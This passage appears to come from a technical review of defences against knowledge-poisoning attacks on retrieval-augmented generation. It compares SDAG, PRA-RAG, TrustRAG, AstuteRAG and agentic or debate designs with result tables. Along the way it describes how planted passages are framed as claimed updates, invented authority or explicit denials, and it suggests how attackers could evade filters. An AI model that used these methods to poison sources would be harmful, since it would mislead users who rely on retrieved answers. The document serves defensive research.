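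Reading passages separately reduces the quality of long answers more than short ones. When Xiang and colleagues had Mistral write short biographies, keyword aggregation lowered its score from a judging model from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because a list of keywords loses most of what a paragraph contains. With decoding aggregation, the version tuned for quality scored 71.2.

Reading ten passages separately takes less than ten times as long as reading them together, since each prompt contains only one passage and the system can run the prompts in parallel. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times those of ordinary RAG. With keywords on RealtimeQA, each question took 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. Tan and colleagues measured about 27 seconds for the same method, on similar hardware but other datasets. The gap is too large for the datasets to explain, so one implementation was probably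 far less efficient or didn't run the readings in parallel.

Decoding aggregation also needs the model's token probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not try it with GPT-3.5 because a commercial interface would have required a separate call for each token and passage.

### SDAG

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, keep all the passages in one prompt but stop them from influencing each other. Normally, the attention mechanism lets a token in the third passage draw on the first two. Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG) blocks this. Token r may attend to token c only if

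$$c\le r\ \text{ and }\ \big(c\in I\ \text{ or }\ r\in Q\ \text{ or }\ r,c\text{ are in the same passage}\big).$$

I stands for the instruction, and Q for the question and the answer that the model is writing. Each passage can draw on the instruction and on itself, while the question and the answer can draw on everything. The method calls the model once, so there is no vote to limit the poisoned passage's influence. The answer still depends directly on that passage, and the method has no certificate.

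Dekel and colleagues inserted passages written with the PoisonedRAG method into retrieved sets for 1,000 questions per dataset. The results for Llama 8B with the E5 retriever are below. Each cell gives accuracy and then attack success, in percent:

| Poisoned | k | Natural Questions, ordinary | Natural Questions, SDAG | HotpotQA, ordinary | HotpotQA, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33 / 41 | 37 / 17 | 15 / 68 | 23 / 41 |
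| 1 | 10 | 35 / 36 | 37 / 10 | 18 / 66 | 26 / 28 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 / 52 | 23 / 39 | 11 / 77 | 13 / 63 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 / 47 | 28 / 24 | 11 / 77 | 17 / 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 / 55 | 20 / 43 | 7 / 82 | 10 / 67 |

SDAG more than halved attack success on Natural Questions when one passage was poisoned, but with three poisoned passages it lowered the rate by only 12 points, from 55%. Adding a filter that removes suspicious passages cut the rate with three poisoned passages to 14%. Retrieving more passages also helped SDAG more than it helped ordinary attention. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, going from five retrieved passages to ten lowered attack success by 13 points with SDAG and by 2 points without it.

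In the table, two poisoned passages in ten did more harm than one in five in every comparison, by 6 to 9 points, even though both are 20%. The share of poisoned passages alone therefore seems not to determine the outcome, although placement also differed. A single poisoned passage always came last, while several were in random positions.

Accuracy improved much less than attack success on Natural Questions. Dekel and colleagues note that SDAG can replace the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. The contrast is sharpest for Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, on HotpotQA with ten passages. Attack success fell from 81% to 27%, while accuracy stayed at 34%. The original rates add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the ordinary responses contained both answers. Some of the drop in attack success may therefore come from responses that still gave the correct answer but no longer mentioned the attacker's.

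It isn't clear why the mask works. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a poisoned passage distort the model's internal representation of the clean ones. In a separate test, the clean passages' representations were indeed less likely to produce the correct answer under ordinary attention. But in the main test with one poisoned passage, that passage came last, right before the question. Tokens can attend only to earlier text, so the poisoned passage couldn't have distorted the clean ones even without the mask. SDAG must have helped there in another way, perhaps by preventing the poisoned passage from attending to the clean ones. Results were similar when the poisoned passage came first or in a random position, which also suggests that distortion of the clean passages isn't the whole explanation.

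SDAG also protected Llama 3 70B, cutting the attack success rate on Natural Questions with five passages from 39% to 18%. It still protected better than ordinary attention when the attacker could see the clean passages or revise the adversarial text after seeing SDAG's response. Without an attack, SDAG lowered accuracy, but brief fine-tuning recovered the loss. SDAG requires control over the model's attention, so customers of a closed model can't add it themselves.

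### PRA-RAG

PRA-RAG, Tan and colleagues' method, selects a typical group of passages before the generator reads anything. By default it retrieves eight passages and forms every possible subset of three, which gives 56 subsets. It turns each passage into a vector, joins the three vectors in each subset, and measures the angles between the subsets. It then picks the subset that needs the smallest angle around it to include more than half of all subsets. It averages the vectors of the three chosen passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and supplies the average to the generator in place of the text. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, Llama 3 8B first turns the average back into text.

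The method relies on a majority of subsets being free of poison. With K passages, ε of them poisoned, and subsets of size n, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}.$$

This is stricter than a majority of clean passages, because one poisoned passage contaminates every subset that contains it. For subsets of three, the percentage of clean subsets is:

| Passages retrieved | 1 poisoned | 2 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 4 poisoned |
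|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63 | 36 | 18 | 7 |
| 12 | 75 | 55 | 38 | 25 |
| 16 | 81 | 65 | 51 | 39 |
| 20 | 85 | 72 | 60 | 49 |

The method therefore tolerates one poisoned passage out of eight, two out of twelve, and three out of sixteen, but not four out of twenty. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as 20% poisoned, but they round down, so with eight passages only one was poisoned.

PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far the chosen subset can move when an attacker changes up to ε passages:

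$$d\big(F(X),F(X')\big)\le 3\hat R$$

F(X) is the vector of the subset chosen from the original passages X, F(X′) is the vector of the subset chosen after the attack, and R̂ is an estimated radius around the original choice. The bound limits an angle between vectors, whereas RobustRAG's certificate covers the answer itself. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the average bound was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) under PoisonedRAG, which allows a very different meaning, and 0.79 radians even without an attack.

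The proof that the chosen subset is clean also assumes that subsets containing poison lie clearly apart from the main cluster of clean ones. Tan and colleagues say in their threat model that they don't assume strict separation, but in their appendix they call a separation condition necessary. An attacker could violate this condition by closely imitating the clean passages. A lone supporting passage could also look atypical. For example, if most of the retrieved passages discuss renewals of Chicago Fire, the chosen subset may leave out the episode guide along with the poison.

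In practice, few attacks succeeded. The table compares the methods under PoisonedRAG with one poisoned passage in eight, again giving accuracy and then attack success in percent:

| Generator and dataset | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 26 / 46 | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B, MS-MARCO | 33 / 18 | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17 / 48 | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 |
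| Vicuna 7B, Natural Questions | 31 / 45 | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| Vicuna 7B, MS-MARCO | 35 / 33 | 40 / 7 | 68 / 1 |
| Vicuna 7B, HotpotQA | 23 / 43 | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

PRA-RAG had the lower attack success rate in every row, but with Mistral, RobustRAG answered more questions correctly. The difference was largest on HotpotQA, where RobustRAG answered 56% correctly and PRA-RAG 37%. Averaging may blur the details that a multi-document question needs, but it also seems to provide part of the protection. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral the three chosen passages as ordinary text, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 1% to 9%.

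Retrieving more passages strengthened the bound. With one poisoned passage, Mistral's bound on Natural Questions fell from 1.28 radians at eight passages to 1.16 at twelve and 1.12 at sixteen. On HotpotQA, attack success fell from 12% to 2% and stayed there. Accuracy, however, rose from 34% to 44% on HotpotQA and then slipped to 40%, and it dropped from 70% to 52% on Natural Questions.

With twelve passages, the bound weakened as the number of poisoned passages rose from one to three, and a third poisoned passage breaks the majority condition. With twenty passages, a 20% poisoning rate means four poisoned passages, which also breaks the condition, yet attack success with Mistral stayed between 0% and 3% on all three datasets. The certificate can't explain that result. The poisoned passages were probably far enough from the rest that the method avoided them even without a clean majority. An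 attacker who aims for the centre of the cluster might do much better.

The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of retrieved passages. Mistral took about 6 seconds per Natural Questions item with eight passages, 18 with twelve and 68 with sixteen. Sampling 200 subsets at random cut the time for sixteen passages to 11 seconds, with little change in attack success.

### Guarantees and results side by side

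Each cell below shows the attack success rate on Natural Questions, in percent, first without the method and then with it. The rates come from different tests, so only the change within each cell is informative.

| | RobustRAG | SDAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The response contains the correct answer | No certificate | The shift in the chosen subset's vector |
| One poisoned passage | 37 → 12 (Mistral, k = 10, keywords) | 36 → 10 (Llama, k = 10) | 46 → 1 (Mistral, k = 8) |
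| Several poisoned passages | Certified accuracy falls to zero at 5 in 10 | 55 → 43 (3 in 10) | At most 1 (4 in 20, no undefended figure) |

Only RobustRAG's certificate covers the answer, and it does so for a minority of the free-form questions. PRA-RAG has the best measured results against several poisoned passages, but they come from a setting that its proof doesn't cover. Neither RobustRAG nor PRA-RAG can help with the original Chicago Fire list. Four of its ten passages were poisoned and none gave the correct total, so a vote would have chosen 24. Only 17% of the three-passage subsets would have contained no poisoned passages.

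## Can poisoned passages be removed before the model reads them?

Filters can remove many poisoned passages, but how well each one works depends on what share of the retrieved passages is poisoned. TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages. It stopped nearly every attack in a test where most of the retrieved passages were planted, but was much less effective when only one in five was. AstuteRAG relies on the model's own knowledge and did better against the single planted passage. Filters also discard clean passages, and TrustRAG sometimes discards all the clean ones.

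Tran and colleagues sort defences by where they act in the pipeline. Sorting filters by the signal they use makes their failures easier to predict:

| Signal | What the filter removes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among planted passages | Groups of near-copies | A lone planted passage; honest near-copies |
| Unusual text | Garbled or statistically odd passages | Fluent false claims |
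| Disagreement with other passages | The minority view | Planted passages that outnumber supporting ones |
| Disagreement with parametric knowledge | Claims the model remembers differently | Facts the model never learned or that have changed |
| Dependence on small fragments | Text that ranks high because of a few words | Short passages that are on topic throughout |

Two of these signals treat agreement in opposite ways. If three passages say that Chicago Fire's fourth season has 24 episodes, a similarity filter flags them as suspicious, while a majority test counts their agreement as evidence that the number is right. The passages alone may not show whether three honest sites reported the same fact or one attacker wrote all three.

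### Text that looks odd

A common filter measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold, on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally. If the model gave every token in a passage a probability of 1/100, the passage's perplexity would be 100.

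Some early attacks added strings of odd tokens to raise a passage's rank, which also raised its perplexity. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 143 for clean documents from Natural Questions. Documents with such strings averaged 989 when the attack targeted Contriever and 5,726 when it targeted ANCE. But planted documents that included the question itself averaged 119, and fluently rewritten ones averaged 74. Both averages are below that of the clean documents, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to remove clean documents before these.

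*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, and two of those seven use planted instructions instead of false evidence. A perplexity filter changed the success rates of these seven attacks by at most two percentage points on Natural Questions, but on MS-MARCO it lowered two of the seven rates by 16 and 20 points.

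A second filter in the benchmark removes passages whose vectors are unusually long. On Natural Questions, it missed 90% to 100% of the passages planted by the seven targeted attacks and removed no clean ones. However, the benchmark ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so an attacker had no reason to produce long vectors.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues intervene during retrieval. Their first method, RAGPart, relies on the fact that a retriever usually gives part of a document a vector similar to that of the whole document:

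1. It splits every document into N fragments and encodes each one separately.
2. It averages the vectors of every possible group of r fragments. With N = 5 and r = 3, each document gets ten averages.
3. It searches the collection once for each grouping, which produces ten ranked lists.
4. It returns the documents that appear in the most lists.

Suppose that f fragments of a document contain text planted to raise its rank. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging weakens a single such fragment enough to make it harmless, so only groups with two or more count as poisoned. With one planted document, the method is safe if those groups are a minority:

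$$\binom{N}{r}-\binom{N-f}{r}-f\binom{N-f}{r-1}<\frac12\binom{N}{r}$$

With five fragments, two of them poisoned, and groups of three, the left side of the condition is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 poisoned groups, which is below 5. If the system joined the fragments as text before encoding them, one poisoned fragment could corrupt a whole group, so nine of the ten groups would count as poisoned. With three poisoned fragments, even RAGPart has seven poisoned groups, and the condition fails.

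RAGMask first retrieves more documents than it needs. It then hides a few tokens at a time and recalculates each document's similarity to the question. If hiding them lowers the similarity by at least a set amount δ, RAGMask deletes those tokens. It then ranks the shortened documents again and keeps the best. RAGMask has to run the retriever many times for each question, whereas RAGPart does its extra encoding in advance.

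In tests with four retrievers and two collections, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the retrieval of planted documents. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask kept more of the relevant documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the retriever returns a planted document, whatever the generator then answers, so their attack success results measure exposure.

Their test documents also differed from most poisoned passages discussed so far, because they were random irrelevant documents with text added to make them rank high. A short false passage about season 4 of Chicago Fire doesn't need added text to rank high, because every part of it is already on topic. RAGMask might delete the words "Chicago Fire season 4" from this passage, but it might also delete them from the accurate episode guide. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the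 example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which is false but relevant to the question.

### TrustRAG and the search for near-copies

TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages with K-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each passage's vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then removes groups that look planted. In the second stage, the generator answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

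Clustering is suited to filtering out attacks that plant several texts for one question, because those texts make the same claim and often begin with the same words. In the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues planted five texts per question and retrieved five passages. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 78% to 96% of the retrieved passages, depending on the attack. TrustRAG cut the success rates of the seven targeted attacks from 51–97% to 3–6%. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, then answered 68% to 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% without an attack or a filter.

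RAGDefender, from Kim and colleagues' *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), also uses similarity among planted passages. It estimates how many retrieved passages are planted and discards the ones most similar to each other, without calling the generator. It should therefore have the same difficulty as TrustRAG when only one passage is planted.

The five Chicago Fire passages illustrate that difficulty. If K-means splits them into two groups, one may contain the paragraphs on eels and the 1871 fire, and the other the three passages about the series. The poisoned passage would then be grouped with the episode guide, because both give episode counts. Removing that group would also remove the correct answer.

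Zhurekbay and colleagues tested TrustRAG with one planted passage among five. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent, without and then with TrustRAG:

| Model | Plain assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 → 63 | 87 → 53 | 77 → 70 | 89 → 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 47 | 83 → 51 | 66 → 53 | 88 → 50 |
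| GPT-4o-mini | 49 → 43 | 73 → 43 | 79 → 66 | 84 → 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 → 47 | 65 → 39 | 83 → 62 | 79 → 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 → 50 | 60 → 34 | 82 → 72 | 69 → 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 → 44 | 48 → 30 | 60 → 40 | 60 → 26 |

TrustRAG hardly affected plain assertion, but it lowered explicit denial by 33 to 38 points on every model, even though denial explains why it conflicts with the model's memory. The result for denial is the opposite of what Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest, which is that the filter struggles with passages that offer such an explanation. The drops are also too similar across models to depend much on what each model knows. More likely, the clustering stage, which doesn't involve the generator, removed the same denial passages each time, perhaps because their style differed from the Wikipedia text around them.

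Rewording planted texts could in principle hide them from a clustering filter. The benchmark allows a test of this because it includes two versions of CorruptRAG, one built from a template and one reworded by a language model. When planted texts filled most of the set, TrustRAG missed 0% of the template texts and 1% of the reworded ones. When the collection also contained several passages written to support the correct answer, it missed 3% of the template texts and 12% of the reworded ones. This is a mild test because even the reworded texts kept a part that matched the question, so they still had a lot in common. A harder test would use several false passages with different openings, styles and supporting details.

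### The clean passages that TrustRAG discards

On Natural Questions, the benchmark's false-removal rates for TrustRAG may understate the share of clean passages it removed. The published averages are 1% to 10% under the seven targeted attacks, but most of these sets contained few clean passages. With the template version of CorruptRAG, about 70 of the 500 retrieved passages were clean, and the published detection accuracy implies that TrustRAG removed about 15 of them, or roughly a fifth. The published rate for that attack is 3%, probably because it is an average over questions that counts a question with no clean passages as zero.

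One failed attack provides a better estimate. Phantom tries to make the system refuse to answer, but the retriever returned almost none of its texts, so TrustRAG was filtering sets that were essentially clean. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Clean passages removed | Accuracy without a filter | Accuracy with TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26 | 99 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 31 | 97 | 59 |
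| MS-MARCO | 50 | 97 | 69 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 45 | 99 | 90 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) | 29 | 99 | 58 |
| Natural Questions with guiding passages added | 100 | 100 | 72 |

The accuracy columns are more informative than the false-removal rates, which count supporting passages, distractors and unrelated passages together. Removing a distractor may be harmless or even helpful, but the model may be unable to answer without the only supporting passage. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed 31% of the passages but lowered accuracy by 38 points, perhaps because many questions need two passages and losing either one prevents an answer.

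For the last row, Zhang and colleagues added five passages per question that GPT-4o-mini had written to support the correct answer. Each of these guiding passages began with the question, so they resembled each other much as planted texts do. Under the seven targeted attacks, TrustRAG removed an average of 78% to 98% of the clean passages in this expanded collection. Zhang and colleagues confirmed from its logs that it often discards the whole retrieved set, even when every passage is benign.

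Ordinary supporting passages are usually less alike than these poisoned passages. But a real collection can also contain benign near-copies, because newspapers reprint agency stories and companies keep several versions of the same manual.

The same experiment shows how much correct evidence can do without a filter. The next table gives accuracy and then attack success, in percent, for the reworded CorruptRAG attack on Natural Questions:

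| Guiding passages added per question | No filter | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 88 | 70 / 4 | 23 / 69 |
| 5 | 36 / 50 | 71 / 5 | 70 / 31 |
| 30 | 74 / 20 | 71 / 6 | 83 / 16 |

With 30 guiding passages per question, the unfiltered system was slightly more accurate than TrustRAG. Part of the unfiltered system's improvement came from guiding passages pushing planted ones out of the top five. TrustRAG's accuracy stayed near 70% regardless of how much correct evidence the collection held, probably because it had removed nearly all the passages and GPT-4o-mini was answering from parametric knowledge.

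### AstuteRAG and the model's own account

AstuteRAG uses parametric knowledge directly by having the model write a short text about the question from memory. The model then merges this text with the retrieved passages and answers from the merged version. For Chicago Fire, a model that remembers the episode count as 23 adds a passage supporting that number, which may help the merging step reject 24.

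Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it in the same setting as TrustRAG, with one planted passage among five. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent, without and then with AstuteRAG:

| Model | Plain assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 → 42 | 87 → 71 | 77 → 51 | 89 → 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 28 | 83 → 34 | 66 → 34 | 88 → 52 |
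| GPT-4o-mini | 49 → 21 | 73 → 28 | 79 → 20 | 84 → 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 → 44 | 65 → 56 | 83 → 66 | 79 → 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 → 9 | 60 → 7 | 82 → 4 | 69 → 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 → 47 | 48 → 48 | 60 → 54 | 60 → 62 |

On GPT-5.2, AstuteRAG nearly eliminated all four kinds of attack. On GPT-5-mini it only cut denial from 79% to 68%, and on DeepSeek it made almost no difference.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole reason. Sceptical instructions cut denial on GPT-5-mini to 18%, so that model could resist the false answer on most of these questions. The merging step may be the problem. If the model writes the attacker's claim into the merged text, the final step receives it as part of a single account instead of as one source among several. String matching may also have inflated the rates, because a merged account could lead the model to mention both answers.

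The number of planted passages matters at least as much as the model. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, so their attack success rates, in percent, can be compared roughly:

| Attack | Passages planted | No filter | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 1 | 49 | 43 | 21 |
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 62 | 5 | 58 |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 1 | 79 | 66 | 20 |
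| CorruptRAG, reworded | 5 | 88 | 4 | 69 |

The studies used different questions, passages and scoring, so small differences between their results mean little, but these gaps are too large to ignore. Five planted texts formed a group that TrustRAG could detect, while a single planted text did not. With AstuteRAG, the model's single recalled account competed with up to five passages that all gave the same false answer.

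AstuteRAG did much better against planted texts meant only to make the system refuse to answer, because those texts offer no rival to the answer the model recalls. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of one such attack, JamOracle, from 87% to 1%.

### When the poisoned passages are in the majority

A filter can also compare the passages' claims and remove passages whose claims are in the minority. PRA-RAG does something similar by selecting a typical subset. Like a vote over separate readings, this approach fails when planted passages outnumber supporting ones, no matter how many distractors are also present.

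Very few planted passages may be enough to mislead the model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count how many of the top five passages for each of their Natural Questions items supported the correct answer. For most questions, only one did. Two planted passages would therefore usually outnumber the supporting ones, even though they make up just 40% of the five.

A majority test can also remove a correct minority view when nobody has attacked the collection. If a broadcaster corrects a show's episode count but four fan sites still list the old one, the test could remove the broadcaster's page, even though it is the best source in the set. Counting independent sources instead of passages would help if the fan sites had copied each other, but a filter can't always tell copying from independent agreement.

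### When the model's knowledge is wrong or old

TrustRAG's second stage and AstuteRAG both assume that the model's memory is a useful check. The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much this reduces accuracy when memory has gaps. GPT-4o-mini answered 98% of the Natural Questions items correctly with guiding passages in the collection and no attack, but only 67% to 73% with TrustRAG and the targeted attacks. So for roughly a quarter of the questions, the collection contained an answer that the filtered system failed to give. Most of these were probably questions that the model couldn't answer from memory.

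Outdated knowledge in the model may do more harm than missing knowledge. Suppose a company extends parental leave from 16 to 20 weeks, but the model learned the old policy in training. AstuteRAG would have the model write a text supporting 16 weeks and then merge it with the new handbook paragraph. This text would act much like a poisoned passage. If an attacker also planted a page giving 16 weeks, the model's memory would support the attack.

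Neither study tested this case separately. AstuteRAG's result for claimed updates on GPT-5.2 is excellent, falling from 82% to 4%. But as with sceptical prompts, the same process might reject genuine updates just as reliably.

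## Do systems that search repeatedly or debate resist better?

A system that can search again resists a single poisoned passage better than one that retrieves once and answers, at least when the collection holds good evidence. In Korn's May 2026 comparison, a passage presented as an update misled the single-pass system on 82% of the questions it could otherwise answer, a searching agent on 44%, and a system that uses code to inspect a much larger body of text on 24%. Agents that search a simulated web have done far worse, and debate mostly produced responses that did not choose an answer.

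### Four designs

All four of Korn's systems use GPT-5-mini and the same Wikipedia collection. The single-pass system is the standard design and puts Contriever's top ten passages in one prompt.

The agent has one tool that searches the collection and returns ten passages, and another that opens a document by its identifier. The model chooses its own search terms and decides when to stop. For the Chicago Fire question, it could run a second search for the season finale and check that episode's number.

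The debate system, MADAM-RAG, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. It gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, and a further copy, the aggregator, combines their answers. In every round after the first, agent i writes

$$r_i^{(t)} = L\big(q,\ d_i,\ y^{(t-1)},\ e^{(t-1)}\big)$$

where L is the language model, q is the question, d_i is the agent's own passage, and y and e are the aggregator's previous answer and explanation. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer. The first round resembles RobustRAG's separate readings. From the second round on, the explanation can carry a poisoned passage's argument to the agents that hold clean ones.

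*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the fourth design. It stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length and opening. The model writes code to search the text, cut out pieces and send them to further model calls. It receives only short extracts of what the code prints, and it stops when it has stored a final answer. For Chicago Fire, a few lines of code could collect every sentence that mentions season 4 and an episode count, which would put 23 and 24 side by side.

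### 921 questions and one poisoned passage

From the questions with good evidence in Contriever's clean top ten, Korn dropped 229 whose false answer was also a valid one, which left 921. (The paper puts the number before this step at about 1,070, but its cost estimates use 1,150, and only that figure leaves 921. It would also raise the 31% of questions with good evidence to 33%.)

Each question had one poisoned passage, in two versions that promoted the same false answer. The unoptimised version is a plain false paragraph, and the optimised one is a claimed update in the manner of CorruptRAG. The table gives attack success rates in percent, among questions that the system answered correctly without poison and for which the poisoned passage was retrieved:

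| Design | Correct without poison | Unoptimised passage | Optimised passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agent | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

The agent and the recursive system resisted the plain false paragraph about equally well. With the claimed update, their rates differed by 19 points, far more than the margin of error of about three points on each rate. The debate system answered few questions correctly without poison, so its rates cover fewer and probably easier questions.

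The optimised passage succeeded against all four systems on 119 questions and against none of them on 114. The correct answers had a median length of 15 characters in the first group and 56 in the second. An episode count is only a few characters long, so it resembles the answers in the vulnerable group.

### What the success rates count

A second GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, gave each response one of seven labels. Three are for correct answers: confident, uncertain, or correct with the contradiction pointed out. Two are for wrong answers, confident or uncertain. The remaining labels are for responses that list several answers without choosing and for responses with no answer. The next table groups the labels for all 921 questions with the optimised passage, in percent:

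| Design | Correct | Several answers, none chosen | Wrong | No answer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 16.5 | 10.9 | 72.6 | 0.1 | 83.0 |
| Agent | 51.5 | 18.2 | 29.3 | 1.0 | 45.9 |
| Debate | 26.8 | 52.2 | 1.5 | 19.4 | 51.9 |
| Recursive | 69.1 | 1.5 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 27.0 |

Korn says that an attack counts as successful only when the system is fooled, but the debate system's results don't fit that description. It gave a wrong answer to 1.5% of the questions, yet its attack success rate is 51.9%, so nearly all of the "successes" must be undecided responses that listed the attacker's answer along with others. At least 16.6 points of the agent's 45.9% attack success rate must also have come from undecided responses.

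If we count only answers that commit to a wrong value, the agent and the recursive system tie at 29%, and debate has by far the lowest rate. The recursive system's share of correct answers was 17.6 points higher than the agent's, and its share of undecided answers was lower by almost the same amount. How much this matters depends on the use, since a user who learns that the sources give both 23 and 24 can check them, while a program that needs a single number can't.

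In one of Korn's examples, the question is who became chief executive of the Indian company Wipro in 2016. The single-pass system gave the attacker's answer, Rishad Premji. The agent reported the conflict, noted that most documents named Abidali Neemuchwala, and chose him. The recursive system gave only Neemuchwala's name. The debate system listed both men as correct. Korn picked examples in which the four responses differed, so the examples illustrate the labels but don't show how common each response is.

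It is harder to tell how often the systems noticed the conflict. The judge labelled 21.6% of the debate system's responses as correct with the contradiction pointed out, compared with 14.9% for the agent, 12.7% for the recursive system and 7.5% for the single pass. In a check of 384 responses against human labels, this label was right only 48.5% of the time, so the true rates may be about half as high. About 33 of the checked responses had this label, too few to show whether the judge was wrong equally often for all four designs. The judge also gave the label to 17% of the debate system's responses when the collection held no poison.

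### Separating retrieval from framing

To separate the optimised passage's better retrieval from its more persuasive framing, Korn took the questions for which both versions were retrieved, a set he calls Q∩, and compared the attack success rates (ASR) there:

$$\text{framing effect}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{optimised}}(Q_\cap)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unoptimised}}(Q_\cap)$$

The retrieval effect is whatever remains of the total gap. In percentage points:

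| Design | Total gap | Retrieval effect | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 50.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Agent | 34.5 | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | 19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

The recursive system's retrieval effect is near zero because its larger input already contained the unoptimised passage for 94.5% of questions, compared with about 61.5% for the other systems.

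For the agent, as for the single pass, the small retrieval effect depends on the order of the calculation. When retrieved, the unoptimised passage succeeded on 17.1% of questions and the optimised one on 45.9%. Increasing persuasiveness first, with retrieval held at 61.5%, raises attack success by about 18 points, and better retrieval then adds the other 17. So the figures don't establish Korn's calculation that 88% of the agent's extra vulnerability comes from framing.

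The two versions differ in more than framing, since the optimised text is also much shorter (its argument is limited to 30 words) and repeats the question. Tone alone probably explains little. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, while no rhetorical style changed the odds of an error by more than a third. But a claimed update also gives the model a reason to dismiss the other passages.

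Korn suggests that debate filters out this persuasive language, since debate's framing effect is close to zero. But debate's attack success rate mostly measures how often the system listed several answers. A system that lists every answer its agents report will include the false one no matter how persuasive the passage is.

He also found words typical of the attack, such as "outdated", in 63% of the agent's wrong responses and 34% of the single-pass system's, and concluded that searching can amplify the attacker's framing. A simpler explanation may be that the agent describes its search as it answers, so it has more room to repeat such words.

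### Recursion or 2,600 passages?

Korn retrieved 100 passages per question for the recursive system, then added all the remaining passages from the same Wikipedia articles. This gave the system about 2,600 passages, while the single pass and the debate had ten. Whole articles are likely to contain more passages supporting the correct answer than a top ten, which would reduce the poisoned passage's influence.

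He counters that the recursive system received the unoptimised passage more often than the other systems did and still resisted it well. This shows that it could cope with higher exposure. But the step that raised exposure also added clean text, so the result doesn't show whether the resistance came from the method or from that text.

The arrangement of the text may also have helped. The system sorted passages by article and placed the poisoned one at the end of its group, where it would look out of place because it was short and began with a question. In one response, the recursive system dismissed the false claim as part of an "isolated/garbled passage". A poisoned passage written like the surrounding article might succeed more often.

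Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's recursive system may gain more from accessing text through code than from calling further models. They tested it on 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents. It answered 91.3% correctly, compared with 51.0% for GPT-5 with code and ordinary BM25 search. A version that could write code but not call further models reached 88.0%, so access to the text through code produced most of the gain on this task. The calls mattered more on another task, which required labelling nearly every line of a long text, and raised the score from 36% to 56%.

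The obvious test is to give GPT-5-mini the same 2,600 passages in one prompt. Korn considers this infeasible because he puts the model's limit at 128,000 tokens, and about 90% of the inputs are longer. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab give GPT-5's limit as 272,000 tokens. If GPT-5-mini has the same limit, more than half of the inputs would fit, since their median length is about 212,000 tokens.

The attacker also did not adapt to any of the designs. An attacker who expected an agent could plant passages for its likely follow-up searches, and one who expected a debate could write a passage that answers objections. The rates in the comparison are therefore closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

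### Debate on RAMDocs

In Korn's test, the debate system failed to commit to an answer on 41.4% of the questions even without poison. His version differs from the original in using GPT-5-mini instead of the original models and in showing the agents each other's raw responses instead of the aggregator's summary. (The second change follows the original team's published code, which doesn't match their paper.)

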